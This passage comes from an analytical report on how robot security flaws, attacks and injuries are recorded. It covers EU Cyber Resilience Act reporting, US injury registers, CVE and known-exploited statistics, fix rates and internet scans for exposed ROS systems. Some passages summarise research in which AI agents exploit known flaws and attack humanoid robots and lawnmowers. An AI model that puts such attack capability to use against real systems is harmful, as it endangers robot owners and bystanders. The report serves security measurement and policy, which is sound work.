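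The list also mixes accidents with security flaws. Both entries under consumer robots are ways of breaking into a product, and one of them is Failure First's own test of a PiCar-X, a small robot car with the default PIN 1234. Another entry concerns more than 30 CVE records in MCP, which is a standard for connecting AI models to software tools, not a robot. The announcement describes cyber-physical attacks as "not theoretical", but its examples are vulnerabilities and demonstrations, and it does not mention the Ecovacs attacks.

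Failure First scores each incident from 0 to 4 on physical harm, scale, the machine's autonomy, the weakness of regulation, and the likelihood of a repeat. The maximum is 20, and a score of 10 to 12 counts as high. These two invented cases show the problem with adding the five numbers together:

| | Unused flaw in an unregulated robot | Freak death involving a remote-controlled machine |
|---|---|---|
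| Physical harm | 0 | 4 |
| Scale | 0 | 0 |
| Autonomy | 3 | 0 |
| Weakness of regulation | 4 | 0 |
| Likelihood of a repeat | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | **11** | **4** |

The harmless flaw scores nearly three times as many points as the death. In the real collection, vandalism of delivery robots scores 14 points, the same as the da Vinci entry, which includes hundreds of reported deaths.

The lowest score among the 38 incidents is 7, which Failure First takes as a sign that things tend to go "meaningfully wrong" when embodied AI fails. A simpler explanation is that minor incidents seldom reach the news or an accident database, and that people compiling a list in one day choose memorable cases. Failure First also concludes that weak regulation (an average of 2.8) and the likelihood of a repeat (3.2) contribute more to severity than physical harm (1.9). This result depends on how Failure First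 designed the scales, since a point for weak regulation isn't comparable to a point for injury. Failure First also has an interest in the finding, because it has used the scores to argue for changes to European AI rules.

The collection would be much more useful for measuring attacks if each entry covered one event and stated whether anyone had deliberately interfered with the machine and, if so, whether by computer or by physical force. Vulnerabilities and laboratory tests could go in a separate list.

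## Do mandatory reports fill the gaps?

Most of the records described so far exist because someone chose to report a flaw or an attack. Some laws make reporting compulsory. The most relevant one for robots is the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting duty took effect on 11 September 2026. European authorities should now learn of some attacks that companies would otherwise have kept private, but the public will see little of this information. Older US registers record large numbers of injuries, but most have no specific place to record an attack.

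### What robot makers must report in the EU

The duty applies to manufacturers of "products with digital elements", which are hardware or software that can connect to a device or network. A company that sells a robot under its own name counts as the manufacturer even if another company built it, and foreign companies have to report if they sell in the EU. The Act also covers a manufacturer's cloud service if the robot needs it for one of its functions, so the reports could include attacks on cloud flaws like the one in Shark vacuums.

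The Act excludes medical devices, type-approved road vehicles and certified aviation products, so it doesn't cover surgical robots or most self-driving cars. It also excludes products developed or modified exclusively for defence. It would probably cover the Vision 60, because both security teams and armed forces use it, but not any version made exclusively for military use.

Manufacturers have to report two kinds of event:

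- **An actively exploited vulnerability** is one that a malicious actor has used, according to reliable evidence, against a system without its owner's permission.
- **A severe incident** harms, or could harm, a product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions. An incident is also severe if it has put malicious code into the product or its user's network, or could do so.

The first definition fits robots better than CISA's because it doesn't mention malicious code. It would clearly cover the thief who steered the invented delivery robot with ordinary driving commands. It also doesn't require the flaw to have a CVE number or a known remedy, both of which CISA requires for its known-exploited list.

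The second definition could cover attacks that don't involve a flaw. Hijackings like those of the Ecovacs vacuums might count as severe incidents today even if the attackers used only stolen passwords. Sammy Azdoufal's access to DJI's vacuums was not malicious, so it would not make the flaw "actively exploited", though DJI might still have to consider whether the access was a severe incident. Neither definition mentions injury.

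The Act doesn't require reports of flaws that nobody has exploited, so most of the 38 flaws in the consumer robot study would not have had to be reported.

The reporting duty covers products that were already on the market, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). Another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, says it continues after a maker stops supporting a product. But companies don't have to report exploitation they knew about before the duty began. From 11 December 2027, the duty also applies to organisations that support open-source software, as Markovic (2026) explains in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*. These may include the organisation behind ROS.

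### The clock for an attack discovered on a Monday

At 9 am on Monday 1 February 2027, a customer tells the delivery robot company that one of its robots has driven off. At 3 pm, an engineer checks the robot's log and finds commands from an unknown laptop.

According to the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu, the European Commission's guidance treats a company as aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. The reporting period therefore probably starts at 3 pm. But the guidance isn't binding, and Addleshaw Goddard warns that a customer complaint can start the period. A cautious company might therefore count from 9 am.

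| Deadline | What the company sends |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 February, 3 pm | An early warning that names the company and product and, if known, the EU countries where the robot is sold |
| Thursday 4 February, 3 pm | A general description of the vulnerability and the exploit, and any steps that the company has taken or that users can take |
| Monday 1 March, if a fix comes out on 15 February | A final report on the flaw's severity and impact, the fix and, if known, the attacker |

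The final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. If the company never produces either, no final report is due, although the authorities can ask for an interim report. For a severe incident, the final report is due one month after the second notification, whether or not the company has fixed anything.

The company reports through an online platform run by ENISA. Each report goes to ENISA and to the national response team in the country where the company makes most of its product security decisions. A company with no EU base usually reports in the country of its authorised representative or, if it has none, that of its main importer, distributor or largest group of users.

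The company also has to tell affected users about the attack. If the robot had hit a cyclist, this rule would not require the company to tell the cyclist, who isn't a user.

If nobody reads the log, the reporting period may never begin, and the Act doesn't require the company to search its older products for signs of an attack.

### What becomes public

ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the fields on the reporting form. An incident report must state within 24 hours whether the company suspects unlawful or malicious acts, which most accident records don't include. A CVE number is optional in the early warning. The form has no separate fields for injuries or the number of machines affected, so a company would have to mention these under "impact". It also has no general product category for robots, so ENISA would probably have to identify robots by name.

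The national response team passes the report to its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is sold, and gives product safety regulators the information they need. The team can delay sharing sensitive details. In rare cases, ENISA receives only a partial report at first, but it still learns that the company has filed one, so its count of reports should be complete.

The public can learn about a report in only a few ways. ENISA adds a reported vulnerability to the European Vulnerability Database if the flaw is already publicly known, a remedy is available and the manufacturer agrees. A national response team may announce an incident if doing so would help contain it or otherwise serve the public interest. ENISA must also write a report on trends every two years, with the first due by September 2028. That report goes to a group of government representatives, but ENISA includes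 relevant findings in its wider report on EU cybersecurity.

No official figures for the first three months seem to be public. Even a published total would be hard to interpret, because a flaw that criminals used to hijack a thousand vacuums might produce one vulnerability report, while an attack on software shared by five robot makers might produce five. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the platform's first version does not record when companies became aware of an exploited vulnerability, so its data would not show how quickly they reported it.

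The platform will later accept voluntary reports of vulnerabilities, incidents and near misses from anyone. These reports could include cases like Azdoufal's, but the authorities have to keep them confidential.

### Can the Act keep up with AI?

*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) argues that AI agents are making the Act obsolete before most of it takes effect in December 2027. According to the paper, the Act relies on four unstated assumptions: that finding flaws takes scarce human skill, that a maker can know a product's exploitable flaws when it goes on sale, that exploitation is rare enough to notice, and that fixes keep pace with discoveries. The paper argues that the Act can survive if the first assumption fails, because makers can concentrate on the most important flaws, but not if the other three fail.

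The main evidence is 3,549 vulnerabilities with known exploits. In 2018, the median time from disclosure to the first exploit was 771 days. It fell to 68 days by 2021, about five by 2023 and zero by 2025. By then, 54% had an exploit on or before the day of disclosure. A second analysis, using the European Vulnerability Database, showed a similar fall. But 1,628 of its 1,632 records were also on CISA's known-exploited list, so it provides little independent confirmation, a limitation stated in the paper.

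These figures cover only exploited vulnerabilities. The paper puts these at under 1% of all CVEs, and that share is falling. Of 1,000 new CVEs, fewer than ten would be exploited, about five of them by the day of disclosure. The data cover software in general, and the paper has no equivalent figures for robots. Most of the fall came before AI agents were in use. Mayoral-Vilches replies that fixes were already too slow and that AI removes whatever time was left.

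The evidence on AI itself is older. In one 2024 experiment, an agent exploited 87% of 15 known flaws with their descriptions and 7% without them. Models have improved greatly since, so these results probably understate the threat.

The most important claim for the reporting duty is that automated attacks will make exploitation either constant or almost undetectable. Constant attacks are the smaller problem because the Act makes a flaw reportable only when there is evidence that someone *has* exploited it, so failed attempts don't count. Undetected attacks are a more serious problem for robots because so few people seem to check robots' logs, but this was already true without AI.

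Mayoral-Vilches describes a certificate that reflects a robot's security at one moment and quickly goes out of date. The strongest reply to the paper's wider argument is that the Act requires makers to act throughout a product's support period. A maker that learns its product no longer meets the security requirements must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it, and an outdated certificate doesn't end that obligation. The paper is still right that a duty to fix robots is less useful if their owners rarely install updates.

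The paper proposes continuous defence by AI agents. Its tests use the Robot Immune System, a product of this kind sold by Alias Robotics, where Mayoral-Vilches works. With the product installed, an attacking AI agent achieved 14% of its objectives on a Unitree G1 instead of 79%, and 8% on a Hookii lawnmower instead of 75%. The paper doesn't report how many times each test was run, and it doesn't compare the product with simpler measures, such as closing the lawnmower's open maintenance service.

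The paper also says that the agent used 38 vulnerabilities in the lawnmower, but that was the original study's total for all three robots.

Mayoral-Vilches makes predictions that can be checked, including that by the end of 2028 the "actively exploited" rule will produce too many or too few reports and officials will have to reinterpret it. ENISA's first trend report may provide some evidence.

### Official records of injuries

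Three US agencies collect mandatory reports of harm that can involve robots. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) covers vehicle crashes, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers medical devices, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) covers workplaces.

| | NHTSA crash reports | FDA device reports | OSHA severe injury reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Makers and operators of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals | Employers |
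| What triggers a report | Certain crashes in which the system was active within 30 seconds before impact | A device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could | A hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye |
| Approximate size | Several thousand reports since 2021 | More than two million a year | 10,000 a year |
| Robot-related share | All, if driver assistance counts | Small | About 0.1% |
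| Where an attack could appear | Written description | Problem code or written description | Written description |

The FDA's form is the best of the three for recording an attack because its standard problem codes include one for computer security, but someone has to suspect an attack before choosing that code. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh et al., 2016) counted 10,624 reports about surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. A report doesn't prove that the robot caused the harm, and "malfunction" could describe anything from a broken instrument to outside interference.

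*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot-related accidents in OSHA's reports from 2015 to 2022, 54 involving fixed robots and 23 involving mobile robots. At about 10,000 reports a year, OSHA would have received around 80,000 in that time, so roughly one in 1,000 involved a robot. The true share could be higher, because a search misses accidents where the employer's description doesn't make it clear that a robot was involved.

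NHTSA's reports are easier to search because they all concern vehicles with some automation. But two companies may report the same crash. A company can also ask NHTSA to withhold the company's written description of the crash as confidential business information, and any mention of an attack would most likely be in that description.

### Why accident and security records rarely meet

The EU's new security reports often don't cover the machines whose accidents are best documented. Surgical robots and road vehicles have their own US accident registers but are outside the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act covers robot vacuums, but an injury from one at home would not normally appear in any of the three US registers. A comparison of the EU reports with the US registers would therefore be between largely different sets of machines.

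Even when both kinds of record exist for a robot, they identify products differently. CVE records list makers, products and software versions. An FDA report may have a medical device identifier, and a crash report has a vehicle identification number. An OSHA report has the employer's name and a short account of the injury. If the account is only that a mobile robot crushed a worker's foot, readers can't tell whether it was a MiR robot running software with a known flaw.

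*Few accidents are investigated as possible security breaches.* An employer must report an amputation to OSHA within 24 hours but doesn't have to examine the robot's logs first. The FDA requires manufacturers to investigate the cause of the events they report, but they may reasonably stop once they find a worn part. The EU's final incident report is more useful because it must give the likely threat or root cause, but a company writes one only after it has recognised a security incident.

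Confidentiality keeps outsiders from linking attacks to injuries. Researchers can read many US injury reports but not the EU's security reports. EU authorities can read the security reports, but the reporting form has no field for the number of an accident or insurance file that would link an attack to an injury.

A proposed EU law, the Digital Omnibus, would connect some of these records. Companies currently report cyber incidents separately under several EU laws, including those on data protection and financial services, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The proposal would create a single entry point for these reports, built on ENISA's new platform, according to Conventus Law. EU governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). If a hacked robot leaked video of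 someone's home, the company might then be able to file its security and privacy reports together. If the robot also broke that person's wrist, the injury would still be recorded separately.

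## How do robot figures compare with software security data?

The RHC database has 255 robot records, fewer than the number of flaws disclosed across all software on an average day in August 2026. Proportions and delays are easier to compare than totals, but most of the available figures measure slightly different things.

| Measure | Software | Robots | Main problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
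| New CVE records in 2025 | 48,150 | No complete count | Robots have no reliable label |
| New CVE records in 2026 | About 100,000 by mid-November | No complete count | As above |
| High or critical severity | About 1,300 from notable organisations in June 2026 | 30 of 38 flaws in one study | One is a count, the other a share |
| Listed by CISA as exploited | Roughly 0.3% in 2026 | No specialist robot maker found | Too few robot records |
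| Median time from disclosure to exploit | Zero days in 2025 | Unknown | Hardly any known attacks on robots |
| Confirmed fix | 90% for AI software | 49.8% | Robot fixes are harder to see |

### Records per year

The software figures for 2025 and 2026 come from trackers that count CVE records. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 records for 2026 by the morning of 14 November, while the security company VulnCheck had reached 100,222 the previous afternoon. The counts differ by less than 3%, a small gap given that the total has doubled in a year.

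Most of the rise came after the spring. Monthly disclosures increased from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Greig's *Google* (2026), a news report on Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026).

VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the new records to people searching for flaws with AI, so the increase doesn't mean that software became twice as insecure. In *There's only so much code*, an article from Cisco's security research group Talos, Dontje (2026) adds that most of the flaws are in old code from large, widely used products. Microsoft published about 100 advisories a month before June, then 975 in September and 1,415 in October. The October batch is more than five times the size of RHC's robot list. Another reason for the growth, according to Zero Day Clock, a public website that tracks exploitation,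 is that the CVE Program now lets more organisations issue CVE numbers.

Unitree's CVE records are the closest thing to a yearly series for robots, with at least five in 2025 and at least six in 2026. Although that count rose, Unitree's share of all CVE records fell by about two-fifths. The drop is a poor measure of Unitree's security because AI tools can scan millions of lines of public code, but most robot firmware is closed. In addition, the team that used AI to find 38 flaws in consumer robots didn't request CVE numbers for them.

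### Severity

A severity breakdown of all recent software flaws would be hard to interpret, because NIST now often leaves the CNA's score as the only one, and CNAs judge severity differently. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026), an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, avoids part of this problem by looking only at notable organisations. These organisations disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding flaws.

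This count comes from selected organisations, so it can't be turned into a share of all CVEs. In the study of three consumer robots, 79% of the flaws were rated high or critical, but the people who found them also rated them. Of the four UniPwn records on Unitree's robots, two are rated high and two medium. With samples like these, the choice of robot and scorer could easily matter more than any real difference between robots and software.

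A high severity score doesn't identify the flaws that attackers will use first. In *Certifying Ghosts*, Mayoral-Vilches found that for exploited vulnerabilities from 2024 to 2026, the typical delay before listing was between 3 and 11 days in every severity band. Flaws with the highest scores on EPSS, which estimates the chance of exploitation, tended to be exploited later than the rest. These results cover only flaws that attackers eventually used, so they don't show that severity is useless for predicting *whether* a flaw will be exploited.

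### Is any robot on a known-exploited list?

CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) had 1,814 entries in early December 2026, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*. 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker* combines that list with a few other exploited flaws, for a total of 1,825. The tracker's vendors include no specialist robot or drone makers, such as Unitree, DJI, Ecovacs, Universal Robots, MiR or Ghost Robotics.

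Vendor names don't fully show which flaws on the tracker affect robots. Samsung and LG are listed, and both sell robot vacuums as well as many other products. Linux is also listed, and MiR's robots ran a version of it, so an attacker could use a listed Linux flaw against a robot, and the entry would not mention robots.

The European Vulnerability Database adds almost nothing to this check, because nearly all of the 1,634 exploited vulnerabilities it held on 1 July 2026 were also on CISA's list.

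Robot makers could well be absent from the list even if attackers used robot flaws as often as any others, so their absence offers little reassurance. Suppose 0.5% of all vulnerability records end up on the list. At that rate, about 1.3 of the 255 robot records would be listed on average (255 × 0.005), and the chance that none is listed would be about 28% (0.995²⁵⁵).

The current rate is probably lower than 0.5%. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to CISA's list in 2026 up to 27 November, 45% more than the 224 by the same point in 2025, while the number of CVE records roughly doubled. Dividing 324 by about 100,000 records gives a rate of 0.32%. At that rate, the expected number of robot entries falls to 0.8 and the chance of none rises to about 44%.

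Other organisations count exploited flaws differently, and their figures for the first eight months of 2026 differ widely. The table divides each figure by the 57,883 CVE records that Zero Day Clock counted over the same months.

| Who counted | Exploited flaws, January to August 2026 | Rate | Expected among 255 robot records | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 141 | 0.24% | 0.6 | 54% |
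| CISA | 203 | 0.35% | 0.9 | 41% |
| Several catalogues combined | 674 | 1.16% | 3.0 | 5% |

Google's figure covers flaws both disclosed and exploited in that period. The CISA figure is the sum of the monthly totals in 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Additions by Month*. Zero Day Clock combined the lists kept by CISA, the EU, VulnCheck and CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency response centre.

Zero Day Clock advises against dividing these counts. A flaw listed in 2026 may have a CVE record from years earlier, and the number of records grows when more organisations can file them. The rates are good enough to show that an empty result proves little, but they don't measure how dangerous a typical flaw is.

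Finding no robots would be much more informative in the last row's case, but only if someone had searched all the combined catalogues. VulnCheck's own estimate of the share of vulnerabilities that are exploited is higher still, at a steady rate of about 1.4%, as Cornelißen reports. At that rate, the expected number of robot entries would be 3.6, and the chance of finding none would be 3%.

Even if a record-by-record check found none of the 255 robot records on CISA's list, the true rate for robots could be as high as about 1.2% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval), more than three times CISA's 2026 rate of 0.35% for all software. At the 0.35% rate, it would take about 850 robot records for the chance of finding none on the list to fall below 5%. The calculation also assumes that CISA would hear about attacks on robots as readily as attacks on office software, which is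 doubtful when so few people check robots' logs.

No robot maker is on CISA's list yet, but that may change soon because CISA has been adding entries faster. It added 118 from September to November 2026, twice as many as in the same three months of 2025. The list also has entries for MLflow, Langflow and Ray, which developers use to build and run AI systems, so attackers have evidently started using flaws in AI software.

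### From disclosure to exploitation

*Certifying Ghosts* reports that, for software in general, the median time from disclosure to the first known exploit had fallen to zero days by 2025. It also uses the European database to measure how long flaws took to enter an official list. The median was 202 days for flaws published in 2021, 24 days for 2022 and five days for 2023. Part of the drop from 2021 to 2022 is artificial, because CISA's list began only in November 2021 and older flaws were added late.

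The figures for open-source software are less alarming. *An empirical study on vulnerability disclosure management of open source software systems* (2025), which Mayoral-Vilches cites, found that 23% of exploits appeared within a week and 50% within a month.

Some of these measures use the date of the first public exploit, while others use the date of the first sign of a real attack. The difference is especially important for robots because their flaws often become public through researchers who have already built a working exploit. If the researchers publish the exploit with their report, the time to exploit is zero days by the first measure, even if no one ever attacks the robot.

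Public exploits also need checking. According to Peterson's *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (2026), VulnCheck's staff reviewed about 20,000 exploits and write-ups in 2025 and nearly 18,000 more by mid-August 2026. They accepted only about 45% of the new ones from GitHub in 2026, down from about 51% in earlier years. Most of the rejects contained no exploit code, and many others were AI-generated fakes that didn't work. Peterson warns that some commercial products take in GitHub exploits without filtering them. A website's claim that a robot flaw has a "known public exploit" may therefore be wrong. The Open Robotics sample has only eight records, so two or three mistakes would greatly change the percentage with public exploits.

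The Ecovacs attacks provide the only rough estimate of time to exploitation for a malicious attack on household robots. They came about five months after researchers described weaknesses in the vacuums. But if Ecovacs was right to blame stolen passwords, the attackers may not have used those weaknesses, in which case the five months would not measure time to exploitation.

### Time to a fix

Mayoral-Vilches's 2025 thesis, *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, reports that individual robot makers took anywhere from 14 days to an average of nearly 1,500 days, or about four years, to fix flaws. It also estimates that about four in five flaws are undisclosed.

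These figures are best treated as historical. The thesis covers work from 2018 to 2025, and most of the robot flaws that Alias Robotics recorded publicly date from 2018 to 2020, before several of today's best-known consumer robots existed. Outsiders also cannot easily check a figure for undisclosed flaws, because those flaws are missing from public records. There is no good reason to assume that the same share applies today. If it did, RHC's 255 robot records would represent about 1,275 flaws known to somebody.

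More recent cases also cover a wide range:

| Robot | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo | Staff found the flaw in late January 2026, and DJI released fixes on 8 and 10 February | About two weeks |
| Unitree G1, cloud service | Unitree fixed the service after a researcher's report in 2026 | About two months |
| Unitree Go2 | Staff had reproduced the attack by 18 November 2025, and Unitree released a patch on 24 February 2026 | At least 98 days |
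| Universal Robots arms | IOActive reported flaws in 2017, and most of the robots still had them in 2021 | About four years without a full fix |

The times in the table are measured from different events, so they can't be used to rank the makers. DJI's starts when its own staff found the problem, while the Go2's starts after Unitree had already spent weeks on the report.

Averages are especially misleading for the time taken to fix flaws. Suppose a maker fixes three flaws in 30 days each and leaves a fourth unfixed for 1,500 days. The average is 30 days if only completed fixes count. It is almost 400 days if the fourth flaw is included, and it rises every day that flaw stays unfixed. The share of flaws fixed within 90 days of the first report, 75% in this example, would be easier to interpret.

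A comparable software figure would require the date each maker first learned of the flaw, which CVE records don't have to include. The open-source study instead measured the time from a flaw's patch to its public disclosure and found a median of 36 days. Robot owners, by contrast, often learn of a flaw before a fix is available, as with the Vision 60.

### Testing the fix gap

If developers normally patch a flaw before publishing it, most of their records will have a confirmed fix from the first day. That order may explain much of the gap between robots (49.8% with a confirmed fix) and AI software (90%).

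*Type of maker* could produce the whole gap by itself. In this invented example, robots and AI software have exactly the same fix rates once open-source and closed products are separated:

| | Robots | AI software |
|---|---|---|
| Records about open-source products | 20% | 90% |
| Confirmed fixes, open-source products | 95% | 95% |
| Confirmed fixes, closed products | 40% | 40% |
| **Confirmed fixes, all records** | **51%** | **89.5%** |

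The example's totals are almost the same as RHC's, even though its robot makers are no worse than its AI companies. RHC could test this by publishing separate fix rates for open-source and closed products.

*Record age* probably explains less. Makers have had longer to fix older flaws, and robot records go back to at least 2017, while much of today's AI software is newer, so age alone should favour robots. But makers will never fix robots they have stopped supporting, so very old records may stay unfixed. Comparing records from the same quarter by the share that had a fix 180 days after publication would remove this problem.

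*How a fix is confirmed* matters a great deal, but it probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The robot figure would reach 90% only if makers had fixed 103 of the 128 flaws that lack a confirmed fix, about four in five, and left no evidence that RHC accepted. Unitree's reported but untested G1 firmware may be one such case. But some flaws do remain unfixed, such as the Go2 flaw that Unitree expected to leave unpatched in the education version.

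Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap. With 255 records, the 95% confidence interval around 49.8% is about 44% to 56%, far below 90%. The gap shows that outsiders can confirm fixes much more often for AI software than for robots. Slower repairs probably also explain part of it, given the robots that went years without a fix, but the published figures aren't enough to determine how much.

### Flaws per product, machine, line of code or hour

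Raw counts favour companies with few products and little outside scrutiny. *Normalisation* means dividing the count by some measure of size or effort so that the comparison is fairer. The result depends heavily on which measure is used, as these three invented makers show:

| | Vacuum maker | Humanoid maker | Warehouse robot maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded flaws | **40** | 12 | 6 |
| Models on sale | 20 | 2 | 2 |
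| Robots in use | 2,000,000 | 6,000 | 1,500 |
| Lines of code | 2 million | 6 million | 1 million |
| Hours of outside testing | 2,000 | 1,200 | 100 |
| Flaws per model | 2 | **6** | 3 |
| Flaws per 1,000 robots in use | 0.02 | 2 | **4** |
| Flaws per million lines of code | **20** | 2 | 6 |
| Flaws per 100 hours of testing | 2 | 1 | **6** |

Bold marks the worst figure in each row. Every maker has the worst figure on at least one measure. The humanoid maker has the most flaws per model but the fewest per line of code and per hour of testing.

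Dividing the number of flaws by the number of products corrects for a large product range, but the result depends on what counts as a product. If the vacuum maker sells one design under 20 names, it has made only one product, with 40 flaws.

*Dividing flaws by installed base*, the number of units in use, can be seriously misleading. Researchers found nine flaws in the Hookii lawnmower and saw 267 of the mowers connected, which is about 34 flaws per 1,000 machines. For Shark vacuums, one flaw divided by the 1.5 million serial numbers that a researcher saw is about 0.0007 per 1,000. The lawnmower looks about 50,000 times worse, but the Shark flaw may have exposed hundreds of thousands of homes. The number of machines each flaw exposes is a better measure of public risk. Neither machine count is a true installed base, because both include only devices that were connected while the researchers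 were looking.

*Dividing by code size* comes closest to measuring programming quality. But robot makers rarely publish their code, and a robot that runs Linux contains millions of lines that its maker did not write. Counting those lines would make the maker's programming look much better.

*Dividing by testing hours* corrects for how much each robot has been tested. It would be the most useful measure for comparing makers if researchers recorded their hours. In the example, the warehouse robots have the fewest known flaws mainly because hardly anyone has tested them. Testers also tend to find the easiest flaws first, so the fairest comparison uses each robot's first 100 hours of testing.

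### Cameras, control systems, cars and ships

Software as a whole is a poor comparison group for robots. Its vulnerability totals depend heavily on Microsoft, open-source projects and other suppliers, and AI tools are now searching their code on a huge scale. According to Dontje, only 3 of Microsoft's 975 September advisories concerned flaws that attackers had used, and robot vacuums are unlikely to follow the same pattern as Windows.

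*Connected devices*, such as home cameras and routers, are the fairest comparison for consumer robots. They have the same mix of cheap hardware, closed firmware, a phone app and a cloud service, and their owners often don't install updates. Several camera makers, including Hikvision, Dahua and Reolink, are on the 0dayNews tracker. If robot vacuum makers aren't, the reason may be that there are so many cameras and that some accept connections directly from the internet, whereas many robots connect through the maker's cloud service.

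*Industrial control systems* are a better match for robot arms and warehouse robots. Like these robots, they move heavy equipment, stay in service for many years and are difficult to update because stopping them halts production. The tracker includes Rockwell, Schneider Electric, Siemens and Unitronics, which all make industrial controllers. Some of these companies also sell ordinary software, so each entry would need to be read before it is used as an industrial example.

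Cars are useful for comparing physical harm because they can hurt bystanders and have their own crash reports. They are less useful for vulnerability records because carmakers, like specialist robot makers, are missing from the tracker's vendor names, and because cars go through an approval process that robot vacuums don't.

A fair study would compare robot vacuums with home cameras and robot arms with industrial controllers, because comparing all robots with a single group would mix toys with factory machinery. It would also use products of similar age and price and the same definition of a fix.

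Figures for a whole industry can mislead when they include flaws that aren't specific to it. In the October 2026 maritime database that Kovacs described, only 37 of nearly 30,000 entries were maritime-specific. A robot database built the same way could include every known flaw in Linux, Wi-Fi chips and phone software, which would make it many times larger than RHC's without adding any new robot flaws.

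The maritime database's fix rate would also be useless for comparison. According to *Blue Initiative Offers Maritime Sector a Dedicated Vulnerability Repos* (Muncaster, 2026), the database publishes a flaw only once a patch is available. Every entry should therefore have a fix, whether or not shipping suppliers repair flaws faster than robot makers.

The number of specialised flaws on record is also a poor guide to attacks. In August 2026, the US Coast Guard and the FBI boarded two oil tankers in the Gulf of Mexico after cyber-attacks on their systems. Muncaster reports claims that the hackers interfered with propulsion and navigation. RHC's database has about seven times as many robot records as there are maritime-specific records for ships, but no publicly confirmed attack on a robot in use has been nearly as serious as the tanker attacks.

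## What can public databases say about real-world risk?

Counting flaws is a poor way to predict attacks because flaws are only one ingredient of risk, which is the chance of an attack multiplied by the harm it does. An estimate of the yearly harm from attacks on one type of robot needs five numbers:

expected harm = robots in use × share that attackers can reach × chance that someone attacks a reachable robot × chance that the attack works × average harm from a successful attack

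Public databases supply only part of this:

| Part of the estimate | What the databases contain | Better sources |
|---|---|---|
| Installed base | Nothing | Sales figures, industry surveys |
| Exposure | How close an attacker has to be, but not how many robots are within reach | Internet scans, makers' server logs |
| Attacker interest | Known-exploited lists, which seem to include no specialist robot maker | Decoy robots, police and insurance files |
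| Chance of success | Attack complexity, public exploits and fixed versions, but not how many owners have updated | Tests on robots in use |
| Consequence | Ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and sometimes a judgement about physical danger | Injury registers |

In this invented example, a maker has 10,000 warehouse robots in use. Strangers can reach 5% of them, someone attacks 2% of those each year, half the attacks succeed, and one successful attack in 20 injures a person. The expected number of injuries is 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.25 a year, or one every four years on average.

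If a researcher publishes an exploit that raises the success rate from 50% to 80%, the estimate rises from 0.25 to 0.4. But if the yearly attack rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 20%, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.025 to 2.5, even with the success rate fixed at 50%. A vulnerability record mainly helps estimate whether an attack would work, while most of the uncertainty is about whether anyone will try.

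### Counting the robots that strangers can reach

Researchers usually measure exposure by scanning the internet. They send a short message to every public address and record which addresses reply as a robot would.

DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues (2018), in *Scanning the Internet for ROS*, did this for the first version of ROS. Each ROS system has a central program, called the master, that keeps track of the robot's other programs and trusts anyone who connects to it. The team at Brown University searched about 3.7 billion addresses in four stages:

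1. Find the addresses that accept connections on the port (a numbered channel) that a ROS master normally uses.
2. Discard those that also answer on a port that is normally closed, because some computers answer everything to frustrate scanners.
3. Send the rest a simple web request, to which a ROS master replies with a particular error.
4. Ask the remaining systems for the names of their data channels and settings, without reading any sensors or sending any commands to motors.

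The three scans, from December 2017 to January 2018, found 144, 122 and 102 ROS systems. Only 19, 13 and 12 of these were recognisable as robots, meaning they showed signs of both a sensor and a moving part, and no sign of a simulator. The rest included simulations, systems with only sensors, and ROS masters with nothing connected. The robot counts are approximate because the team relied on the names of data channels and did not check for real hardware.

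Two of the robots belonged to the researchers. For an earlier project, the researchers had opened a path through their router to one of the two, a two-armed Baxter, and accidentally left it open for several months.

With the owner's permission, the researchers also tried to take over a robot at the University of Washington. They could see through its camera and play sounds, but they could turn its neck only after the laboratory sent them a file describing the command format. A stranger who can reach a robot therefore can't always fully control it.

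The latest full repeat seems to be *Understanding the Internet-Wide Vulnerability Landscape for ROS-based Robotic Vehicles*, which Chen, Der and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, presented in February 2024. They used much the same method.

| | Brown, 2017–18 | Irvine, September–November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| ROS systems found in each scan | 144, 122, 102 | 202, 196, 185 |
| Average per scan | 123 | 194 |
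| Different systems across the three scans | About 238 | 381 |
| Systems present in all three scans | 41 | 61 |
| Share on university or research networks | Over 70% | About 35% |
| Average number of cleaning robots | None reported | 57 |

The average number of systems found per scan rose by nearly 60%, mostly because of the cleaning robots. Without them, it would have risen by 12%, to about 137. The Irvine team also found an average of ten autonomous vehicles and eight drones per scan that showed no sign of being simulations. But 82 systems per scan fitted no category, so it would be misleading to summarize the results as "190 exposed robots".

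Each total of distinct systems is the sum of those that appeared in one, two or three scans. Only about one system in six appeared in every scan, which shows how quickly exposure changes. DeMarinis and colleagues saw many robots come online for a few hours or days and then disappear, so a single scan can miss many of the robots that are exposed at some point in a year.

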